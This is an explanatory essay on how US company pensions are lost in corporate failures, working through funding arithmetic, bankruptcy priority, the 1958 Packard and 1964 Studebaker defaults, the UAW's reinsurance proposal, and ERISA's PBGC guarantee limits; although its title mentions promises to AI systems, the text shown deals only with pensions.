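# Broken pension and retiree promises in corporate bankruptcies, and what they imply for long promises to AI systems

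## What a company pension promises and what insolvency does to it

A company pension is an employer's promise to pay a worker an income after retirement. Half a century can pass between the first day of work that counts towards a pension and the last payment, and many companies do not last that long. The American carmakers Packard and Studebaker defaulted on pensions in 1958 and 1964, and steelmakers and airlines did so on a far larger scale after 2000. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the US law on private pensions, which also created a federal insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC). How much a retiree loses when an employer fails depends on how much money the employer had set aside, where that money is held, how bankruptcy law ranks the claim for any shortfall, and whether anyone insures the pension.

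### Two kinds of plan

In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises a benefit set by a formula, however much the plan's assets turn out to be worth. The US Department of Labor's *Types of Retirement Plans* gives a typical formula of 1 percent of average salary over the last five years of employment for every year of service. A worker who averaged $60,000 over those five years and had 20 years of service would receive $12,000 a year.

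A defined-contribution plan, such as the American 401(k), carries no such promise. The employer, the worker or both pay into an individual account, perhaps 5 percent of earnings a year, and the worker receives whatever the account holds. If markets fall, the worker bears the loss. The employer owes nothing more once it has made its contribution, so its later insolvency leaves little unpaid. A worker can still lose contributions that the company deducted from wages but never forwarded, and an account invested mostly in the employer's own shares can lose most of its value if the employer fails.

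When an employer with a defined-benefit plan fails, it may still owe most of the pensions it promised, which is why most broken pension promises have involved these plans.

### What the promise costs, and when the employer pays

To compare a promise of future payments with money in hand, actuaries compute its present value: the sum that, invested today at an assumed rate of return, would cover every payment as it fell due. For a level monthly payment P over n months at a monthly rate i, the formula is

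present value = P × [1 − (1 + i)^−n] / i

Suppose the pension of $1,000 a month runs for exactly 20 years. (A real pension usually runs until death, so actuaries must also estimate how long people live.) At 5 percent a year, i is 0.05/12 and n is 240, so the present value on the day of retirement is about $151,500. The payments total $240,000, and investment returns supply the difference.

An employer can meet this cost in two ways. Pay-as-you-go means setting nothing aside and paying each month's pensions out of that month's revenue, which costs almost nothing while the workforce is young and a great deal once there are many retirees. Prefunding means setting assets aside while workers are still earning their pensions. At the same 5 percent, deposits of about $369 a month over the worker's 20 years of service would grow to the full $151,500 by retirement. Prefunding requires less cash, but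 it matters more here that the money already exists if the company disappears.

Even an employer that prefunds conscientiously can be far behind because of past-service liability, the cost of pension credit granted for work done before the plan or a benefit increase existed. If a company adopts the 1 percent formula today and credits a worker who is about to retire with all 20 years already served, it immediately takes on a debt of $151,500 with no assets against it. Raising the formula to 1.5 percent for past years would increase that debt by half. Employers commonly pay off such debts in instalments over many years, and until they finish, the plan is short of money even if they have made every payment.

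The plan's underfunding is the amount by which the present value of promised benefits exceeds the plan's assets. It is an estimate that varies considerably with the assumed rate of return. A plan that holds $90,900 against our retiree's pension is 60 percent funded at an assumed return of 5 percent. At 4 percent, the pension's present value is about $165,000, and the same assets cover only 55 percent of it.

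### Why the pension fund survives the company

Money that a company earmarks for pensions in its own accounts still belongs to the company, and its creditors can claim it. To keep pension assets separate, Title 29 of the U.S. Code, which contains the relevant part of ERISA, requires trustees to hold a benefit plan's assets in trust, with exceptions for insurance contracts and a few other arrangements. Those assets "shall never inure to the benefit of any employer", and trustees may spend them only on benefits and the reasonable expenses of running the plan. Employers can take money back only in limited circumstances. For instance, a company that pays in too much through a mistake of fact generally has a year to recover the money.

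A bank that lent to the company therefore has no claim on the pension fund. The Department of Labor's fact sheet *Your Employer's Bankruptcy* tells workers that their retirement funds should be secure from the company's creditors, and that ERISA requires employers to fund promised pensions adequately. The second assurance is less reliable than the first. *The Effect of Firm Bankruptcy on Retiree Benefits* (2014), a Congressional Research Service report by Carol Rapaport, points out that a plan may lack the required funding by the time the employer enters bankruptcy. The trust protects only the money already in it, so the plan has to claim any shortfall from the company alongside the other creditors.

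### The order of payment in bankruptcy

American companies usually enter bankruptcy under one of two chapters of the Bankruptcy Code. Chapter 7 covers liquidation, in which the business closes and a trustee sells its assets and distributes the proceeds. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Making it a Priority* (2019) explains that the ranking of creditors is much the same under both. Secured creditors hold a claim on particular property, such as a bank's claim on a fleet of trailers, and are paid first from the proceeds of that property. Next, the money goes to unsecured creditors whom Congress has given priority for policy reasons, including people owed the costs of the bankruptcy itself and workers owed recent wages. General unsecured creditors share what is left, which is often very little, in proportion to their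 claims.

Suppose a company's assets sell for $100 million in a liquidation. Banks with mortgages on its factories take $70 million, and the costs of winding up, unpaid wages and other priority claims take another $20 million. That leaves $10 million for suppliers, bondholders and a pension plan with a shortfall, which together hold $100 million of general unsecured claims, so each receives 10 cents per dollar owed.

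Pension debts fall almost entirely into this last group. Rapaport describes claims for retiree pensions and health benefits as unsecured and without priority. The Code gives priority to an employer's unpaid contributions to a benefit plan, but only up to a cap and only for work done in the 180 days before the bankruptcy filing or the closure of the business. For someone with 20 years of service, that period is about one-fortieth of a career. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, contributions that a company owed under the funding rules but did not make are typically general unsecured claims, though a fraction may qualify for priority and some may be secured in certain circumstances.

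Chapter 11 changes what happens to the company more than it changes the ranking of creditors. According to the U.S. Courts guide *Chapter 11*, existing managers normally remain in charge, and an automatic stay stops creditors from collecting old debts. The company can borrow new money by offering the lender a "superpriority" over other unsecured creditors, which pushes older claims further back. It then proposes a plan that sorts creditors into classes and states what each will receive. A class accepts the plan if creditors holding at least two-thirds of the voting claims by value, and more than half by number, vote for it. Once the court confirms a plan of reorganisation, the company is free of its earlier debts except as the plan provides.

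A liquidation ends the pension plan along with the employer. In Chapter 11, the company may keep the plan or, with the court's approval, terminate it, according to the IRS's *Retirement topics*. An airline or steelmaker can therefore leave bankruptcy and keep operating without its old pension debt. Chapter 11 does not guarantee that the company will survive, since the law also allows the business to be liquidated under that chapter.

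### What one retiree recovers

If the employer in the earlier example fails when the plan is 60 percent funded, the trust holds $90,900 of the $151,500 present value of the retiree's pension. The remaining $60,600 becomes a general unsecured claim, which yields $6,060 at 10 cents on the dollar. Together, these are worth $96,960, or 64 percent of the promise. Without insurance, the pension falls from $1,000 a month to $640.

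In general, if f is the funded share and c is what unsecured creditors receive on the dollar, the retiree recovers f + (1 − f) × c.

| Funded share of the promise | Creditors receive nothing | Creditors receive 10 cents | Creditors receive 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pay-as-you-go) | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 94% |

The 10 cents is an assumption, and actual recoveries vary widely. The example also divides the fund evenly, whereas American law ranks the members of a plan that ends without enough money, so some would recover more than 64 percent and others less. Still, the example shows that retirees are protected mainly by funding. Starting from the 60 percent plan, ten more points of funding raise the recovery by nine points, while doubling the payment to unsecured creditors raises it by four. The bankruptcy court's ranking of creditors therefore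 hardly matters to a retiree with a well-funded plan, but a retiree whose employer paid benefits as they came due, with no fund, depends entirely on it.

Advocates for retirees want to change that ranking. *Protecting Retiree Benefits in Bankruptcy* (2026), a policy paper, proposes that Congress create a priority claim for vested pension benefits that neither the plan's assets nor the federal guarantee covers. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Protecting Employees and Retirees in Business Bankruptcies Act of 2025*, has a section on claims for pension losses and another on priority for severance pay and contributions to benefit plans.

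A higher priority for pension claims would take money from other creditors. If the pension shortfall makes up $30 million of the $100 million of unsecured claims in the liquidation above, a priority just ahead of the other general creditors gives the pension plan all of the last $10 million. Our retiree's recovery rises from 64 to 73 percent, and suppliers and bondholders get nothing. The Congressional Research Service records the usual objection, that the losers may include tax authorities, customers and people whom the company has injured. Critics also worry that fewer companies could reorganise. A Chapter 11 plan must normally pay priority claims of this kind in full and in cash, so a large new one could force some companies to liquidate, and their workers would lose their jobs as well. How often that would happen is an empirical question, and presumably depends on the size of the pension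 debt relative to the company's other debts.

### Three ways to lose a promised benefit

A default of the kind just worked through is only one way in which a worker can end up with less than expected.

Workers can also lose a pension by leaving before it vests. A pension vests when the worker can no longer forfeit it by leaving the job. If a plan vests after ten years, a worker who leaves after nine gets none of the pension the employer promised, even if the company is healthy and the fund is full. ERISA limits how long an employer may make workers wait. When a bankrupt employer terminates its plan, all members become fully vested in what they have earned so far, including people who would have forfeited everything by resigning the week before. This gives them a right to a pension but adds no money to the fund, so a fund that was already too small has to cover more claims.

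Default is the loss that occurs when a plan ends without enough assets to pay what it owes. The worker has met every condition and the debt is valid. More prefunding, a higher rank among creditors, or insurance would have helped, but faster vesting would not, because the worker had already earned the benefit. The PBGC's federal guarantee covers part of the loss in most private defined-benefit plans, up to a legal maximum.

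Last, an employer can lawfully withdraw a benefit it was never bound to provide. Federal law does not require employers to offer a retirement plan or to continue one, according to the Department of Labor's booklet *What You Should Know About Your Retirement Plan*. An employer may therefore stop workers from earning further pension benefits. A worker halfway through a 40-year career would keep the pension earned in the first 20 years but earn none for the next 20. The loss can be heavy for someone who had planned around that pension, but the employer has not defaulted, and the worker has no debt to claim in bankruptcy court.

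Health cover for retirees is a separate promise that is especially easy for employers to withdraw. Employers have often reserved the right in the plan's documents to change or end it. They usually pay for it out of current revenue, and Rapaport notes that federal law neither requires them to prefund it nor provides any public insurance. An earlier report for Congress, the Congressional Research Service's *Employment-Related Issues in Bankruptcy* (2005), says that pensions are generally protected, though bankruptcy can reduce them substantially, whereas a bankrupt employer may be able to cut or end health and life insurance. In the worked example, the funded share of health cover is zero, so a retiree with a binding promise recovers only the 10 cents on the dollar, and one whose employer had kept the right to cancel may have no claim.

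## 1950–1964: the Packard and Studebaker defaults and the proposal for pension insurance

The American argument over pension insurance started with two defaults at the Studebaker-Packard Corporation, formed in 1954 when Packard of Detroit merged with Studebaker of South Bend, Indiana. The company ended the Packard workers' pension plan in 1958 and the South Bend workers' plan in 1964, and neither plan held enough money to pay what it owed. In *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business*, the law professor James Wooten (2001) traced how these defaults led the United Auto Workers (UAW), the union at both plants, to propose insuring pensions. The most detailed figures on the South Bend plan are in *Unemployment Among Older Workers* (1971), the record of a Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing at which former Studebaker workers and a former executive testified.

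### How the 1950 plan worked

Studebaker's plan took effect in November 1950 under an agreement with the UAW. A worker who retired at 65 with at least ten years of service received $1.50 a month for each year worked, up to 30 years. That came to $45 a month for a full career, on top of Social Security.

The plan gave people credit for years they had worked before it existed. Without that credit, a man who was 60 in 1950 would have reached the plan's compulsory retirement age of 68 with only eight of the ten years he needed to qualify. By the end of 1952, 731 people had retired under the plan, on pensions for which nobody had saved during most of their working lives. Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana, who chaired the 1971 hearing, said the plan's liability for this earlier work was close to $25 million on its first day.

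Studebaker agreed to fund pensions for new service as workers earned them and to pay off the past-service debt over 30 years. Merton Bernstein, a law professor and a severe critic of private pensions, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that this was one of the best arrangements then in use. The tax authorities required an employer to pay only the cost of current service plus interest on the past-service debt, so a company could lawfully leave the debt itself unpaid indefinitely. The authorities worried more about employers paying too fast than too slowly, because contributions reduced taxable profits. An employer could deduct no more than a tenth of the past-service cost a year.

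The choice of schedule makes a large difference over the 14 years that the Studebaker plan lasted. For a debt of $25 million at an assumed interest rate of 3 percent, the figures are roughly these:

| Schedule | Yearly payment | Still owed after 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Interest only, the legal minimum | $0.75 million | $25 million |
| 30 years, the UAW's standard | $1.28 million | $16 million |
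| One-tenth a year, the most an employer could deduct | $2.5 million | Nothing (repaid in about 12 years) |

A company on the 30-year schedule could therefore make every payment on time and still owe almost two-thirds of the original debt when its plant closed.

The agreement also limited what the company owed. Clifford MacMillan, Studebaker's former vice-president for industrial relations, told the committee that the company had agreed only to contribute to a fund that would provide pensions, not to provide them itself. If the fund fell short, workers had no claim on the company's cash, factories or other businesses unless the company had missed a contribution that was already due. In the earlier formula, f + (1 − f) × c, the contract set c at zero even if the company was rich.

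Studebaker's pension fund made money on its investments, and careless investment does not explain what followed. Chase Manhattan Bank managed the fund, which held bonds, government securities and approved stocks but could not buy Studebaker shares. The company contributed about $30.4 million over the plan's life, and the fund eventually paid out $37.9 million.

### The Packard plan ends, 1958

Despite the merger, the company shut Packard's Detroit car operations in mid-1956 and terminated the workers' pension plan two years later. According to Wooten, these workers got even less than the Studebaker workers would receive in 1964.

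Studebaker was still running its South Bend plant and contributing to a separate pension trust there. The company split the pension plan in two, so that the Packard workers had a claim only on their own trust. The UAW local in South Bend sided with management. Its members stood to lose otherwise, because their fund was years away from covering its past-service debt and any money that went to Detroit would have come out of it. The union therefore could not easily fight for the Packard workers without taking from its members in South Bend.

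After the threat of a lawsuit, Packard's retirees settled for 85 percent of their pensions, which cut the average from $59 a month to $50. Another 434 people who were eligible to retire but had stayed at work received cash worth a little more than a year and a half of benefits. About 3,300 workers under 60 had vested rights and got nothing. Bernstein, who gave these figures to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, considered Packard a worse failure than Studebaker.

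Few of the workers who lost a pension had much chance of earning another. More than two years after the shutdown, researchers interviewed former Packard workers, most of them over 40. Of these, 22 percent had not found a new job, and another 20 percent had gone into service work, where pensions were rare.

In Wooten's account, the episode convinced Walter Reuther, the UAW's president, that the union had to protect its members from default risk.

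### Higher benefits and a later funding date

A year after the Packard default, the union and the company agreed to raise pensions at South Bend. With each earlier increase, they had given the company another 30 years to pay for past service.

| Agreement | Monthly benefit per year of service | End of the 30-year funding schedule |
|---|---|---|
| November 1950 | $1.50 | 1980 |
| June 1953 | $1.75 | 1983 |
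| September 1955 | $2.25 | 1985 |
| September 1959 | $2.40 for service before 1959, $2.50 after | 1989 |

The plan was 30 years from full funding in 1950 and still 30 years away in 1959. Over the same period, the pension for a 30-year career rose from $45 a month to more than $72. An agreement in December 1961 raised the benefit to $2.50 a month for every year of service.

Restarting the schedule made these increases look cheap. A company that has paid $1.28 million a year for nine years towards a $25 million debt at 3 percent still owes $19.7 million. If it starts a new 30-year schedule, the same yearly payment covers a debt of $25 million, so the company can promise another $5.3 million of past-service benefits without raising that payment. If the company closes before the schedule ends, the cost falls on the people still waiting for a pension.

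After the 1959 agreement, Studebaker's pension contributions fell gradually, from about $2.6 million in 1959 to about $2 million in 1963, although a shrinking workforce may explain part of the decline.

The union had reasons for accepting such terms. Workers at South Bend expected the same pensions as other car workers, and MacMillan testified that the plan differed very little from those at General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. A 30-year schedule was reasonable at a company likely to last 30 years, but Studebaker's prospects were far weaker than those of the other carmakers.

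### What the South Bend workers received

On December 9, 1963, Studebaker announced that it would stop making cars in South Bend. More than 7,000 people lost their jobs. The company and the union signed a termination agreement the following October, and the pension plan ended on November 1, 1964.

The rules for dividing the fund had been in the plan since 1950. The trustee first bought annuities, under which an insurer pays an income for life, for everyone already retired and for eligible workers who had reached 60. The annuities cost $21.56 million and paid this group's pensions in full. The remaining $2.45 million went to 4,080 vested workers between 40 and 59, who received an average of $600 each, about 15 percent of the value of their pensions. Vesting generally required ten years of service, and workers who had not vested received nothing.

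| Group | Packard, 1958 | Studebaker, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Already retired | 85% | 100% |
| Eligible to retire but still working | Cash worth about a year and a half of pension | 100% |
| Vested, under 60 | Nothing | About 15% |

The payment order made the South Bend plan look both better and worse funded than it was. If $2.45 million was 15 percent of what the younger vested workers had earned, their pensions were worth about $16.3 million. Adding the retirees' $21.56 million gives total vested claims of roughly $37.9 million, against about $24 million in the fund. An equal division would have paid everyone about 63 percent. (MacMillan's statement credits the plan with "accumulated assets" of $37.9 million, but that sum includes $13.9 million in pensions which the fund had already paid before it closed.)

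There is a case for paying retirees first, since a man of 75 cannot go back to work to make up a lost third of his pension and a worker of 45 may find another job. But the cutoff at 60 was harsh. A worker who turned 60 just before the plan ended had an income for life, while a colleague a few months younger, with the same service, received a cheque for perhaps a year's pension. Helen Madick, who had worked at Studebaker for 32 years and was 50 when the plant closed, described herself to the committee as "too young to retire and too old to rehire." Another former worker, A. L. Gaby, wrote that he had lost 22 years of pension rights at Studebaker. At $2.50 a month for each year, those rights were worth $55 a month from age 65, so the average payment of $600 would have replaced about eleven months of that pension.

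Official accounts of the default give consistent headcounts but group the workers differently. The Department of Labor's *Studebaker plant closes* reports that 3,600 workers received full pensions and 7,000 received no more than 15 percent, including nearly 3,000 who received nothing. The PBGC lists 3,600 paid in full, roughly 4,000 paid about 15 percent, and "thousands" under 40 who lost everything. The three groups therefore had about 3,600, 4,100 and 2,900 workers, for a total near 10,600.

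MacMillan's figure of 4,626 pensioners is higher because it counts everyone who had retired since 1950, many of whom had presumably died. At the end of 1964, 3,401 people were drawing pensions. Eligible workers had until November 1965 to apply, which probably explains most of the gap between 3,401 and 3,600. The PBGC's description of the fully paid group as retired workers could mislead, since about 1,200 people retired only during 1964, as the plant emptied. The PBGC also dates the end of the plan to 1963, which is the year the closure was announced.

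### What would have helped

Hartke asked MacMillan to name the worst mistake in the plan. MacMillan chose the repeated benefit increases, and compared the fund to a frog that jumps three feet up a well and slides back two. He thought that without the increases the money would have reached more people, though those at the top would have received less.

The figures partly support him. At the 1950 rate of $1.50 instead of about $2.50, the vested claims would have been around $23 million instead of $37.9 million, and the $24 million in the fund would have covered them. This estimate is rough, because the company would probably have contributed less towards smaller pensions. The agreements MacMillan criticised also did some good. Retirees received the higher benefits for years before the plan ended, and the 1955 agreement introduced vesting, without which the 4,080 workers who received 15 percent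 would have had no claim.

MacMillan also raised the possibility of buying an annuity for each worker every year instead of holding the money in a common fund. Workers would then own annuities that the plant's closure could not affect. He acknowledged that this would have given up much of the investment growth, and that past service was difficult to cover this way. An employer without the money to fund $25 million of past service at once could not buy $25 million of annuities either.

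Giving workers' pension claims a higher rank in bankruptcy would have made no difference, because Studebaker did not go bankrupt. People often assume it did, perhaps because its South Bend car factory closed. Studebaker went on making cars in Hamilton, Ontario, until 1966, and it owned profitable businesses that made engine additives, generators and other products. Its net income in 1966 was $16.4 million, more than the roughly $14 million that vested workers in South Bend had lost in 1964. In 1967 it merged with Wagner Electric and the Worthington Corporation to form Studebaker-Worthington.

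Studebaker could probably have paid the missing pensions over a few years, but it had no legal duty to do so. John Harrington of South Bend wrote to the committee that the company had a moral obligation to its former employees, "perhaps not a legal one." A law that made employers liable for the whole pension, not only for contributions to the trust, would have changed the outcome at South Bend. It would have helped less at a company with no assets left, where the case for insurance is stronger.

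### The union's plan for "reinsurance"

In 1961 and 1962, before the South Bend closure, UAW staff developed a proposal for what they called pension reinsurance. They borrowed the term from insurance companies, which buy cover from one another to limit their losses. Employers with pension plans would pay premiums into a common pool, which would make up the difference when a plan ended without enough money. Wooten identifies the proposal as a precursor of the federal insurance programme that Congress eventually created.

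Bargaining for full funding instead did not appeal to the union because it would have required larger contributions. At South Bend, paying off the original $25 million at the fastest tax-deductible rate would have cost $2.5 million a year, before any contribution for current service. Studebaker's entire contribution averaged about $2.2 million a year, and in four years of the 1950s it was less than $1.6 million. The extra money would most likely have come from wages or from the pensions themselves. Older members, who were closest to retirement and had the most past service, would have had to accept less so that younger members could be more certain of being paid.

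Full funding was also hardest to get from the companies whose workers most needed it. General Motors could have funded its plan quickly, but its workers were in little danger. A company that was losing money could not, and pressing it to do so might have made it close sooner. Insurance would address this problem because healthy companies would pay most of the cost of protecting workers at failing ones. It would let the union keep winning past-service credit and benefit increases without leaving members to bear the whole risk that the employer would close before paying for them.

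Such a pool did not look very expensive. Leonard Woodcock, Reuther's successor, later told a House subcommittee that 20 plans covering about 4,500 UAW workers had ended in 1970, in a union with more than a million members. But those plans were uninsured, so the count could not show how employers and unions would behave once they had insurance.

### Why default risk is hard to insure

Insurers normally cover events that the policyholder does not want and cannot easily cause, but the people protected by pension insurance have considerable control over the insured event. An employer decides whether to close a plant, and it decides with the union how large the pensions are, how quickly to fund them and whether to end the plan.

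A company in Studebaker's position a year before closing, with vested pensions worth $37.9 million, might have no cash for a wage increase and offer instead to raise pensions by 20 percent, from $2.50 to $3.00 for each year of service. The increase would add about $7.6 million to what the plan owes. If the company closed the following year, an insurer that fully guaranteed the pensions would have to cover that $7.6 million, though neither the company nor the union had paid for it. Even if both sides acted without fraud and sincerely hoped the company would recover, insurance would remove their main reason to be careful in case it did not. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency of an insured party to take more risk because someone else bears the loss.

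Setting a premium is just as awkward. Suppose ten companies each have a pension shortfall of $14 million. Nine are strong, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending its plan in a given year. The tenth is weak and has a one-in-ten chance. The expected yearly loss is $14,000 at each strong company and $1.4 million at the weak one. Under a risk-based premium, the weak company would pay $1.4 million a year, about two-thirds of what Studebaker contributed to its pension fund in an average year. The company would already be struggling, and might well take the money out of its contributions to the plan.

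The insurer could instead charge all ten companies the same premium, about $153,000, which the weak company might be able to afford. But each strong company would then pay nearly eleven times its own expected loss, which would give it a strong reason to leave. As strong companies left, the premium would rise for those that stayed, until the weak company again faced a premium of $1.4 million. A private or voluntary scheme would have great difficulty preventing this. The pool can survive only if the strong companies cannot leave, which in practice requires a law that compels them to join.

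Making insurance compulsory does not solve the remaining problem, which is that insurance may replace funding. Without insurance, a shortfall threatens workers' pensions, so their union has some reason to press for larger contributions even at the expense of wages. Insurance weakens that reason and gives an employer short of cash an excuse to contribute as little as the rules allow. The insurer could then have to cover larger shortfalls than existed when the scheme began. Some employers did leave large pension debts with the federal insurer after 1974.

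An insurer can protect itself by covering only plans that keep to a funding schedule, or by excluding very recent benefit increases. These limits make insurance workable but leave workers exposed to part of the risk. A strict funding rule brings back the cost that made the union prefer insurance, and if a company breaks the rule, refusing to pay punishes its workers for the company's conduct. A limit on recent increases would have left many Studebaker workers with part of their pension uninsured, since their benefits had risen in 1955, 1959 and 1961.

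Plant closures also tend to happen together, because a recession or a shift in the car market can ruin several employers in the same year, whereas fires in different towns are mostly unrelated. An insurance pool drawn only from the car industry would have been vulnerable to the kind of decline that closed Packard and Studebaker, which was another reason to spread the risk across the whole economy.

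### From South Bend to Congress

Packard's workers lost more than Studebaker's, yet their case produced no bill in Congress. Wooten argues that this was because the union had no remedy to offer in 1958 but had one ready by the time the South Bend plant closed. The UAW could then present the Studebaker workers as victims of a specific defect in the pension system and propose a specific way to fix it. The comparison is persuasive, but the South Bend closure also eliminated more than 7,000 jobs in one city with a single announcement, and would probably have attracted attention whatever the union did.

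Insurance against default would not have given a pension to the roughly 2,900 South Bend workers who received nothing because they had not vested. Bernstein therefore wanted Congress to require plans to vest workers after one year of service and to fund past-service credit rapidly. He objected to most plans' assumption that companies would last for 30 to 50 years and that people would stay in one job long enough to qualify.

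Hartke introduced the first bill for pension insurance, S. 3071, on August 3, 1964, three months before the South Bend plan formally ended. The Pension Research Council's *Introduction to the Appendices* (2015) describes the bill as very general, with many technical problems left unsolved. It would have protected workers when a plan's assets were inadequate, and also when a plan lost money because it had to sell investments in a hurry to pay benefits. The second protection would have made the insurer responsible for market losses as well as unpaid past-service debt, and those losses would have depended partly on how trustees chose to invest.

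The bill died in committee without a hearing, but Hartke introduced new versions in later Congresses. By the time the Senate held a hearing on the idea in August 1966, large employers, whose premiums the scheme would need, had begun to take an interest. The Senate Finance Committee's *Federal Reinsurance of Private Pension Plans* (1966) includes statements or letters from the National Association of Manufacturers, American Telephone & Telegraph, Firestone and United Air Lines.

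## 1964–1974: the American pension law and what it guarantees

In the ten years between Hartke's first bill on pension insurance and the law that created the PBGC, Congress combined the union's proposal with several other reforms. A committee that President John F. Kennedy set up in 1961 had examined how companies funded and vested their pensions. In 1965 Senator John McClellan of Arkansas proposed standards of conduct for plan trustees, after investigating a union leader's control over benefit funds and finding no wrongdoing. Senator Jacob Javits of New York introduced a broader reform bill in 1967. The PBGC credits him with recognising that defaults threatened the whole private pension system.

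Business groups and many unions opposed Javits's bills, although the United Auto Workers had originally proposed the insurance. Both employers and unions wanted to remain free to settle benefits, vesting and funding through bargaining. The objection was also practical, because no law required employers to offer pensions, and a rule that made pensions more expensive could lead an employer to offer a smaller one or none.

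Public support for reform grew after September 1972, when NBC broadcast *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, an hour-long programme about workers who had lost their pensions. Representative John Dent of Pennsylvania introduced the House bill in January 1973. The House passed it by 376 votes to 4 in February 1974, and the Senate passed its own version a few days later. That August, the House approved the final text by 407 to 2 and the Senate by 85 to 0. President Gerald Ford signed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act on Labor Day, September 2, 1974.

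### What ERISA requires and what it leaves to employers

ERISA limits how long a plan can make workers wait for their pensions to vest. Before 1974 some plans paid nothing to anyone who left before retirement age, however long they had worked. The new law required plans that vested pensions all at once to do so within ten years. The limit is now five years, or seven if the pension vests gradually.

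Employers also have to fund their plans on a schedule. Under the original rules, they paid each year for the pensions workers earned that year, and paid off past-service debt over 30 years for a new plan or 40 for an existing one. A company could no longer pay only the interest on that debt indefinitely. But Studebaker's schedule was also 30 years, so an employer could still obey the law, fail after 14 years and leave a large shortfall. Congress replaced these funding rules in 2006.

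The people who run a plan or invest its money owe legal duties to its members, who can sue them in federal court. The law also requires employers with defined-benefit plans to insure those plans with the PBGC and pay premiums. Strong companies might abandon a voluntary pool, so the requirement helps keep them in, although they can still leave by closing their plans and paying everyone in full.

ERISA does not require employers to offer a pension, and it sets no minimum amount for those that do. It also does not require health benefits to vest, so a retiree whose former employer cancels health coverage must show that the employer made a binding promise to continue it.

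### The monthly maximum

The PBGC does not guarantee every pension in full. The U.S. Code's *Single-employer plan benefits guaranteed* contains the main limits for plans that a single employer sponsors. (Plans that several unrelated employers share have separate and much lower limits.) For someone who starts a pension at 65, the monthly maximum is

$750 × (Social Security's contribution and benefit base in the year the plan ends ÷ the same base in 1974)

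The base rises with wages, so the maximum does too. A second ceiling is the worker's average monthly earnings over their five best-paid consecutive years, and the lower of the two ceilings applies.

For plans that end in 2026, the PBGC guarantees a 65-year-old retiree at most $7,789.77 a month, according to PLANSPONSOR's *PBGC Updates 2026 Maximum Monthly Guarantee Tables* (2025). That limit applies to a pension that stops when the retiree dies, and it falls to $7,010.79 if half the pension continues to a surviving spouse of the same age. In October 2026 the PBGC announced in *What's New for Employers & Practitioners* (2026) that the 2027 limits would be 4.16 percent higher.

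The maximum varies a great deal with age, because someone who starts a pension younger will probably collect it for longer. These are the 2027 figures from the PBGC's *Maximum monthly guarantee tables*, again for a pension without survivor benefits:

| Age when the pension starts | Monthly maximum, 2027 | Share of the maximum at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | $3,651.14 | 45% |
| 60 | $5,273.87 | 65% |
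| 62 | $6,409.78 | 79% |
| 65 | $8,113.64 | 100% |
| 70 | $13,468.64 | 166% |
| 75 | $24,665.47 | 304% |

Most people in plans that the PBGC has taken over have pensions below the guaranteed maximum, so the limit doesn't reduce their benefits. The limit mainly affects well-paid workers in occupations where people retire early.

The same year's table applies even if the worker retires much later. A worker who is 45 when a plan ends in 2027 and retires at 65 in 2047 still has a maximum of $8,113.64. If prices rise 2.5 percent a year until then, that sum will buy what about $4,950 buys in 2027.

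### Recent increases and excluded benefits

To limit the moral hazard of last-minute pension increases, ERISA phases in, over five years, the guarantee on any increase. For each full year since the increase took effect, the PBGC guarantees 20 percent of it or $20 a month, whichever is greater, up to the full amount. The same schedule applies to all the benefits of a plan less than five years old.

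Because of the $20 minimum, small increases become fully guaranteed sooner than large ones. An increase of $500 a month takes five years, one of $50 takes three, and one of $20 takes one. The phase-in therefore does little to deter modest increases, even across a large workforce. The 20 percent increase imagined earlier for a company in Studebaker's position came to $15 a month after a 30-year career. None of that increase would be guaranteed if the company closed within 12 months, and all of it would be if the company closed later.

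As a further safeguard, the U.S. Code gives recent increases this partial cover only if the PBGC finds substantial evidence that the employer ended the plan for a reasonable business purpose and not to obtain the insurance. Otherwise they are not guaranteed at all.

The PBGC also guarantees only pensions that had vested before the plan ended, which excludes workers who vest only because it ended. Other benefits have little or no cover:

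- Supplements that a plan pays to early retirees until Social Security starts generally have no guarantee, because they exceed the normal pension and do not last for life.
- Special pensions that a plan pays when a plant shuts down count as an increase made on the day of the shutdown. If the plan ends within a year of that day, the PBGC guarantees none of the extra amount.
- Someone who owns half or more of the business gains cover at one-tenth for each year the plan has existed, and so waits ten years for the full guarantee.
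- Pensions that workers earn after the tax authorities have ruled that the plan no longer meets the tax code's requirements usually have no guarantee.

Under a law Congress passed in 2006, if a plan ends during its employer's bankruptcy, the PBGC applies these limits as if the plan had ended on the day the employer filed, even if it continued for another year or two.

Under these rules, all 4,080 vested South Bend workers who received 15 percent of their pensions would have received essentially the full amount. A full Studebaker pension was about $75 a month, far below the original maximum of $750. The 1959 increase would have been covered because it was more than five years old when the plan ended. The 1961 increase added only about $3 a month for a 30-year career, so the $20 minimum would have covered it. ERISA's vesting rules would also have given a pension to some of the 2,900 workers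 who had not vested.

### How a plan ends

Most plans end at no cost to the insurer, the PBGC. In a standard termination, the employer closes a plan that has enough money to pay every benefit. Under the U.S. Code's *Termination of single-employer plans*, the plan must give members at least 60 days' notice and have an actuary certify that the assets are sufficient. The PBGC then has 60 days to object. If it does not, the plan buys annuities for its members or pays them in another permitted way, and the employer owes nothing more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation and Single-Employer Plan Terminations* (2016). More than 145,000 plans ended this way between 1975 and 2019, while the PBGC has taken over roughly 5,000.

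An employer that cannot afford to pay every benefit may apply for a distress termination. It has to pass at least one of four tests:

- It is liquidating in bankruptcy.
- It is reorganising in bankruptcy, and the court finds that unless the plan ends, the company will be unable to pay its debts under a reorganisation plan or continue in business outside Chapter 11.
- It satisfies the PBGC, without a bankruptcy, that unless the plan ends it will be unable to pay its debts when due and stay in business.
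- It satisfies the PBGC that pension costs have become unreasonably burdensome, solely because fewer of its workers now belong to its plans.

Every company in the employer's corporate group must pass one of these tests, but not necessarily the same one. A failing subsidiary may therefore be unable to end its plan this way if its parent is profitable. The PBGC must also refuse an application that would break an existing union agreement, so the employer may first have to renegotiate the agreement or persuade the bankruptcy court to release it from the agreement.

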